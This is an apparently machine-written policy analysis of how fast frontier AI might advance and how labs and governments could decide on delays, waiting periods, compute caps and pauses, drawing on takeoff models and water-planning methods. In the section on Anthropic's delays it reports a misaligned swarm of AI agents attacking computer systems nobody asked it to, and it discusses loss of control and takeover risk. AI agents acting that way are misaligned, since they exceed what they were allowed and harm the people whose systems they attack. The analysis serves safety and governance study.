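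In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes the missing link between delay and danger. In the model, having a capable AI adds risk every month, and training a more capable one adds further risk. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. Another month of delay therefore reduces the danger still ahead but adds a month of exposure to the AI that already exists.

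Suppose the cumulative hazard still ahead is 1, which means a 63% probability of disaster, and a month's delay adds 0.03 through longer exposure. In Gan's main case, a month of safety research reduces the hazard ahead by about 8%, so the delay lowers the total by about 0.05. If a month of research reduced it by only 1%, the same delay would raise the total by 0.02. People who agree about every takeoff model can therefore still disagree about whether slowing down is safer.

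Nobody has measured the 8%. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause in the model would have the same effect as outside risk assessments with a government limit on risk. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project judged that those measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75%, with development at full speed, to about 40%. An RDM study would replace the 8% with a wide range, including values at which delay does harm.

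Until someone tests this link, the analyst could work backwards, as the researchers did for the Port of Los Angeles, and calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster to be worthwhile. If a disaster is 100 times as bad as a month's delay, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than one percentage point. People would still disagree about whether it does, but they could focus on estimating that reduction.

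### A six-week delay in three model structures

Forecasters have already used a takeoff model to estimate the effect of a real decision, Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the AI Futures Project thinks this is slightly too low. A modeller gets such an estimate by comparing the dates when these capabilities arrive in runs with and without the delay.

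The effect is small because the calculation assumes that researchers keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and the delayed training run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If research ran about 5% to 7% slower without that help, we would expect a loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42.

Under a waiting period, the company trains each new model on schedule but waits before using it for AI research. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The second delay is longer than the wait because each late model slows the research that produces the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day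 wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. But it uses the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so its result doesn't test that model's structure.

METR's model would give a smaller effect for the training delay. An analyst could imitate the delay by freezing for six weeks the share of research that AI can do. If that share started at 50%, then with METR's growth rates and the middle of its parameter ranges, it would otherwise have risen to about 53%, and research would have been about 1% faster by the end. The freeze therefore loses about a quarter of a day of research, and less than a day even with the fastest automation and the highest returns to labour in METR's ranges. Better AI contributes less in this model because labour has a small weight and research taste is not modelled separately.

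In a third structure, better algorithms help only in larger training runs, as in the extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues. Algorithms that researchers find during the delay are then useless until the run begins, so delaying the run could postpone dangerous capabilities for much longer, by almost six weeks. But Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later stages of training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, delaying the run would achieve almost nothing.

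In Gan's main case, a month of delay at full speed lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. If every lab delayed, losing 2.5 days would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 74.8%, and losing six weeks would lower it to about 72%. An analyst who only varied the parameters of a single takeoff model might never find this difference.

The choice of equations can also change which intervention looks best. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress depends about equally on labour and research compute. In this model, if Anthropic increased its research compute as its researchers became more productive, AI caused less than half of the company's acceleration, rather than the 80% METR guessed. That result favours limits on research compute.

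But estimates of what such limits achieve also differ. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 15% lengthens an 18-month takeoff by about 7 months. Larsen and Dean estimate a one-year extension, though part of the gap may come from different starting points. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap works immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

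### How close existing work comes

AI governance researchers know about RDM. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) both cite RAND's work on it. There are also two proposals to apply it, but the work has yet to be carried out. One would simulate governments, companies and users as separate agents and test policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. The other would give think tanks a shared model to adapt, though they might then all make the same mistakes.

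*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) is the closest thing to a finished study. In it, a regulator has to divide a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests fixed rules under several assumptions about its effectiveness and chooses the rule with the smallest maximum regret. Committing early does little harm unless safety research also makes AI more capable. In that case, the regulator doesn't know how much the compute it gives to safety research will also speed up AI progress.

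This analysis models a decision under uncertainty, with options, scenarios and a rule for choosing. But it uses only one takeoff model and one lab, and represents the lab's rivals as a deadline. It also relies on the same assumed link to harm. In the analysis, moving compute from customers to safety work early in the takeoff reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate.

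The AI Futures Project has proposed an international slowdown and worked through it as a scenario. Larsen (2026), writing for the group in *Plan A*, says that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Larsen wants a large set of competing scenarios, which could give an RDM study detailed plans to test.

### When rivals respond

AI companies and governments can read each other's plans and react, whereas a river's flow doesn't change because a water agency has published a plan.

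Gan's first paper models three competing labs. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller.

The labs race even though each would lose everything in a catastrophe. Acting together, they would keep slowing down until another month of delay lowered cumulative hazard by less than 0.0025, the most extra hazard they would accept to finish a month earlier. For a lab that counts only a third of the hazard, this threshold is 0.0075. The chance to win the commercial lead raises it to 0.083, so each lab gives up far more safety to go faster.

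The last figure is less informative than it looks because Gan assumed the racing speed and then set the strength of competition between the labs to reproduce it. The common rule also nearly stops capability research. By the paper's formula, a 69-month takeoff means using about 0.06% of compute for that research instead of 50%. The numbers are therefore little help in estimating what a moderate agreement would achieve, but they do show why a plan that is good for all the labs together may be bad for each one alone.

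The payoff table in the first section depends on an unstated assumption about rivals. It gives "Stop now" a score of 70 under an intelligence explosion. Suppose the score would be 85 if the rivals stopped too and 20 if they carried on. An average of 70 then requires a 77% chance that they stop. If the chance is below about 54%, "Stop now" scores less than the 55 for "Prepare", and choosing by the worst case leads to "Prepare".

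Rivals' reactions can also mean that a country loses less of its lead by slowing down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down as well, because its companies would have weaker models to copy and steal. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows down by six months. The lead disappears if China is unaffected, but if half of China's progress depends on American models, China slows down by three months and the United States keeps a three-month lead.

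In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) measures the lead in compute instead. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, which makes it look as though it could slow down without losing its lead. One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States doesn't. If three American companies split the US total equally, each would have only three times as much as China.

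Rivals who react are a bigger problem for RDM than for the other methods in this report, because RDM begins by separating what planners control from what they don't. If an analyst draws China's lag at random, regardless of what the United States does, the analyst can't distinguish the two cases in the six-month example. The analyst could add a variable for whether rivals ignore a slowdown, follow it or speed up. But rivals could also read the finished study and choose the response that makes the plan fail. To account for that, the analyst would have to model what the rivals want and let them choose their best response.

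Averaging suffers most when there are several planners. Each lab in Gan's model correctly maximises its own expected payoff, but the combined result is worse for all of them. More accurate probabilities wouldn't solve this, because the labs would still have a reason to race.

### What carries over from water and flood planning

Speed is the most obvious difference. The Environment Agency has decades to prepare for higher sea levels, whereas in Gan's 18-month takeoff, AI makes only half its progress in the first 15 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three. This is most serious for plans based on triggers, because people may not have time to respond. The analysis itself could also come too late if it took almost three years, as the Colorado River study did. A rough version could be much quicker, since METR's model took only about 15 hours to build and write up.

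A takeoff may happen only once, so planners can't observe it repeatedly as they can rivers and tides. METR says it probably can't test its model on data from before 2026, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The lack of data is most damaging to averaging, because weighting the models requires a record of their successes and failures. Info-gap analysis can still help with smaller questions for which someone has a recent measurement, such as how fast a safety team has to work.

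Some mistakes in water planning are expensive but reversible. An agency that has invested too little in conservation can buy water or ration it. But nobody can take back a stolen AI model, and people who lose control of an AI might never regain it. Slowing AI development is easier to reverse, although a country that loses its lead may not get it back. Irreversible mistakes are the biggest problem for info-gap analysis and satisficing, which test whether a plan meets its requirement. Unless the analyst sets separate requirements, both methods count a slightly late product and a permanent loss of control as the same kind of failure.

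Water planners also find it easier to agree on what counts as failure. In the Colorado study, a run failed if Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet. For AI, Amodei would count an authoritarian lead as a failure, while Lifland worries more about unsafe AI. This disagreement affects scenario discovery most, because the analyst must first mark each run as a success or a failure. The analyst could repeat the search with each definition and look for plans that do acceptably under both. If there are none, the disagreement is about values, and more runs won't settle it.

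Experience from water planning should carry over best where one organisation controls the decision, can measure the result and has time to correct mistakes. That roughly describes a company deciding how many people it needs to test its models, but not one deciding whether to stop development on its own.

An international compute agreement would be an intermediate case. The Colorado River's competing users share its water by agreement, which is closer to a common rule for AI labs than to a single lab's promise. Fixed shares are risky because they may add up to more water than the river supplies. A fixed limit on compute could fail for the opposite reason, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

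## What labs and governments have done, judged across the models

No lab or government appears to have published an analysis like the one in the last section, but several have already made decisions that matter for takeoff. To judge these decisions without knowing which takeoff model is right, we can ask what each one would achieve in an intelligence explosion, what we would lose by it if bottlenecks hold, and whether anyone can undo it.

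### Anthropic's delays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

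The first reason depends on whether the acceleration continues, which the takeoff models disagree about. The second depends on it less, because companies will have to learn to control dangerous swarms even if bottlenecks hold and the swarms arrive later.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in the preceding months. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects this research to make up some of the delay, "but far from all".

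Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. If Lifland is right, a rival gains only a few days on Anthropic in those capabilities, though Anthropic may lose sales because its next product comes later. If the delay shortens a three-month lead by six weeks, it must slow Anthropic's progress by much more than 3 days.

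Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining changed its plans. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post of the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors apparently didn't expect a large loss, although one day's price can move for many reasons.

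The employees' new work is easier to defend than the delay, because better security and monitoring are useful at any pace of progress and Anthropic keeps them after training resumes. If bottlenecks do slow progress, Anthropic will have postponed some capabilities research.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests, were not good enough. The pause protects the public from misuse but does little about a takeoff inside the company, where researchers can keep using the unreleased models. It could also give outsiders less warning, because they would see new capabilities later. Anthropic addressed part of this problem by limiting internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

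### A rule that tightens as progress speeds up

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research has the unusual advantage of constraining a company more as its progress speeds up, though it looks like the smallest of these measures. If a company finishes a model every six months, the wait keeps its best model out of capabilities research about 8% of the time. If it finishes one every month, the figure is 47%. The constraint tightens without anyone having to forecast a takeoff or agree that one has begun.

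If bottlenecks hold, a rule that makes researchers wait two weeks before using a new model slows them very little, because the new model hardly helps them more than the old one. The company can also drop the rule the same day if it turns out to be a mistake.

But a company under pressure could drop it just as quickly. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen it. Lifland estimates that such a law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models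 in many small steps.

### OpenAI's target

OpenAI wrote in its September report on research acceleration that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If bottlenecks hold, the company will miss the date but will have spent the money on tools that are useful anyway. If progress accelerates steadily, the company will get faster research and have some time to notice problems. In an intelligence explosion, success would bring the most dangerous period closer. OpenAI could abandon the target at any time, but its rivals would keep any methods they had learned from it.

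Despite the target, OpenAI doesn't reject every slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. He also said companies may have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. OpenAI can therefore stop a training run after an incident, but waiting for an incident means acting late. In a fast takeoff, the first serious incident might be the only one people can recover from.

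### The White House accord and other governments

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December 2026, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

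The companies therefore have to choose auditors before they know the standards, which is probably better than waiting. But Anthropic could begin its delayed training run in January, before the standards exist.

These commitments concern oversight and don't limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If bottlenecks hold, the accord adds some paperwork. If progress accelerates steadily, auditors have time to learn the job and the government can correct weak standards. In an explosion, an annual auditor would miss nearly everything. One working inside the company might notice in time, but would still need someone with the power to act.

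Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that preserve its lead, which is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, even if its proposals are sound. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

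The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But its recitals, which explain how to read the law, say that these duties should not apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. In a fast takeoff, a company might keep its best model for its own research, and the law might not cover it during the most dangerous months. This gap matters much less in a slow takeoff, because companies would probably sell most of their capable models.

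The United States has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is cheap and easy to close, and it could prevent a misunderstanding whether takeoff is fast or slow. It can't slow AI development in either country, but officials who already discuss accidents with each other might find it easier to negotiate a slowdown later.

The table compares the main decisions with the pause on AI research that Lifland recommends.

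| Decision | If bottlenecks hold | With steady acceleration | In an intelligence explosion | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Later products | More time for security work | Slows progress by days or weeks, depending on the model | Yes, except for the lost time |
| Release pause | Later products | Less misuse | Research inside the company continues | Yes |
| 14-day wait | Costs almost nothing | Costs little | Slows each cycle a little | Yes |
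| Automated researcher by 2028 | The company misses the date | Faster research | Brings the danger closer | The target can, the discoveries can't |
| White House accord | Paperwork | Auditors learn the job | Does not limit the pace | Yes |
| Pause on AI research | Large loss of benefits | Smaller loss, some gain in safety | Large gain if rivals join | Yes, but a lost lead may not return |

### Acting early because the costs are unequal

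Most advice on preparing for takeoff is based on the argument that preparing too early wastes some money, while preparing too late could be disastrous. Sarma and colleagues see harms in both, and conclude that planners should look for actions that are useful in every scenario.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each one depends on when advanced AI arrives. Investments in a government's abilities depend on it least: technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. These remain useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a different technology. They would also continue investing in innovation whatever the timeline, but think workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as job losses.

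The argument that unnecessary precaution does less harm than too little precaution is strong for a team of government evaluators, because the possible waste is small and limited. It is much weaker for a pause, which could sacrifice years of medical progress. The argument therefore can't justify precaution in general, and each action needs its own estimate of both harms.

Waiting for observed job losses is also more reasonable in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. If AI learned to do most office work within a few months, a government that started drafting a law only after seeing the losses would be late. Governments could draft the law now and decide later when to introduce it, which would take little effort.

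Other writers recommend preparing specifically for an intelligence explosion. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026. The paper points out that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% five months earlier. It advises governments to learn how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for the effects. Its proposals include reporting requirements, secure and isolated facilities for AI research, and a limit on how fast capabilities can advance.

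Most of these proposals prepare for an action without committing anyone to it. A government can develop ways to verify an international agreement years before it wants one. If bottlenecks do slow takeoff, it has wasted the money it spent developing them. A speed limit that took effect now, however, would impose costs on companies immediately.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't leave all of this preparation to more capable AI because some opportunities will close before it can help. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share AI's benefits, or resources in space, before anyone knows who will be ahead.

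Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the same uncertainty in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) but oppose drastic restrictions meant to control superintelligence. They argue that such restrictions would do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology that spreads slowly. Restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at limiting and repairing damage from any source.

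Some of their proposals, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, are useful under every takeoff model. But they also favour competition and openly released models. Open models spread the benefits and help defenders if bottlenecks hold, but in an intelligence explosion, no one could recall a dangerous model whose weights are public. So resilience isn't automatically the cautious choice. They object that drastic restrictions would do harm if the assumptions behind them were wrong, and the same objection applies to releasing the most capable models.

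### Robust actions and cheap ones

People who disagree about takeoff often support the same actions, above all better security, more disclosure, outside measurement and the capacity to stop. This agreement may mean that the actions are robust, or that they require so little that nobody objects. An action is robust only if it also makes a real difference under the models in which things go badly.

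Disclosure and outside measurement have the widest support. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to that of its own employees, and Lifland supports a law that would require every frontier company to do this. But information helps only if it can change a decision. Suppose a government gives equal weight to the three models in the payoff table, and a perfect report then reveals which is right:

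| What the government can do | Average without the report | Average with the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Proceed | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Proceed or Prepare | 75 | 78.3 | 3.3 |
| Proceed, Prepare or Stop now | 75 | 83.3 | 8.3 |

With the full range of options, the government would choose Proceed under bottlenecks, either Proceed or Prepare under steady acceleration, and Stop now under an explosion. If it can only let companies proceed, even a perfect report would be worth nothing, and real reports are far from perfect. Disclosure without any power to act on it therefore takes little effort but has no value in the short run, though it might eventually persuade lawmakers to create that power.

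The ability to stop AI development adds the most to the value of the other actions. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could follow a well-defined procedure to block releases, training runs and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Johnson reports that Amodei suggests letting a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. A government that never uses this power loses little, but it could misuse it to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Lifland expects disputed judgements about risk to be unavoidable, but still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh their own risks.

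Governments would need to create the power well before they expect to use it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If passing a law takes a year and an intelligence explosion takes less, a legislature that waits for proof of the explosion will pass the law after it is over.

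A capacity to stop also has to work in practice. Anthropic's training delay shows that the company can postpone a run when it chooses, but not that it could halt most of its research within days, with a rival close behind and shareholders watching. Lifland sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for longer ones, and companies could also rehearse a complete stop.

Security is the hardest of the shared actions to classify. Measures that keep out ordinary criminals are useful at any speed of takeoff and not very expensive, but they do little to preserve a country's lead in an explosion if a hostile government can still steal the model. Protection against the best-resourced attackers would be much more robust, but it takes years to build and makes research less convenient. A company can truthfully say that it is investing in security even if it has taken only the inexpensive measures.

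A country that slows down also loses less of its lead if strong security keeps rivals from stealing its models. So it makes sense to begin security work first, even for someone who hasn't decided whether to slow down.

Limits on how far AI builds its own successors may attract the widest agreement. Narayanan opposes broad restrictions but thinks regulating this closed loop is more important than regulating computing power. Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to the same loop. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a pause, but both want a plan that works whether or not an explosion comes soon. That plan could include a rule that tightens only when AI speeds up its own development.

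### Whether to slow down now

These shared actions don't settle whether to slow down, the decision with the largest potential losses. As in the Port of Los Angeles calculation, slowing down is worthwhile on average if the gain under an explosion, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the loss under the other two models, multiplied by their combined probability. If the probability of an explosion is 20%, the gain has to be more than 4 times the loss, and at 50% it only has to be larger than the loss. People can therefore disagree about slowing down because they differ on the forecast, on how much the extra time would improve safety, or on how much would be lost.

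The basic case for slowing down is that safety research takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next one won't destroy humanity. AI can help with this research, but the essay points out that how much time the AI has still matters.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are a "gold mine" of evidence about it, and he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If making AI safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, a short slowdown may achieve little without an agreement with China to extend it.

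Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related criticism that Amodei's strategy assumes developers can make the risks acceptable with careful work and moderate caution. Mowshowitz thinks even the most careful company's standards are far too low. If so, getting rivals to copy them doesn't achieve enough, and Anthropic's own race to stay ahead makes matters worse.

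#### The cost of delayed benefits

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Companies can later reverse a slowdown in AI development, but that would not bring back the people who died because of it.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying AI by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the probability of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by 0.075 percentage points.

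This is a very small reduction to someone who believes that such a disaster is possible and that extra time helps, so for them the calculation favours slowing down. But nobody can measure a change of 0.075 points, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence that the delay reduces the risk at all. However, a one-year slowdown at the frontier might delay cures by much less than a year, since researchers could still use existing models and new drugs would still need trials.

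#### The cost of falling behind

The other main objection is that a careful developer who slows down gives the lead to a careless one. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains Anthropic's position with rough numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60% when another company does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

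The result changes if stopping might persuade others to stop. Suppose things have a 95% chance of going well if everyone stops. Stopping is then the better choice if the probability p that the others follow satisfies

95p + 60(1 − p) > 80

which means that p has to be above about 57%. Nobody knows this probability, but a company could raise it before taking the risk, for example by promising to stop if its main rivals make the same promise.

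The 80% and the 60% are also suspect, because every company has a reason to think that it is the careful one. If each believes that AI is safest in its own hands, they will all race, though they can't all be right. Slowing down by a few weeks also sacrifices much less than stopping. Amodei argues that Anthropic has more influence on the rest of the industry when it leads, but concedes that it would keep some even if it fell behind.

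#### Now or later

People who accept that companies will have to slow down at some point can still disagree about when. If a company has a three-month lead and uses six weeks of it to slow down now, it has six weeks left for later, when the models may be more dangerous and AI may be able to do much more safety research per week. Someone who expects bottlenecks or steady acceleration should therefore save most of the lead.

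In an intelligence explosion, the best moment to slow down may pass before anyone recognises it. The lead may also shrink if a rival's progress accelerates first. The case for slowing down now is strongest for people who think the explosion is already beginning, and when the time is needed for work that later help cannot speed up, such as building secure facilities and negotiating with China.

Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack adequate safeguards than about capping the computing power used for AI research, because a blocked company can continue as soon as it has made its models safer. A safe developer therefore loses little time if bottlenecks hold. Lifland prefers caps for now because the science of risk assessment is too poor to show reliably which models are safe. Caps don't require that knowledge, but they also slow research that isn't dangerous.

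A full pause is the hardest option for both sides to accept, because its downsides are greatest under the models that sceptics believe. Lifland would end the pause if talks with China fail, which would limit those downsides. But negotiators can almost always hope for progress in another month. Governments that want the sceptics' support could agree on an end date before the pause begins and require a new decision to extend it.
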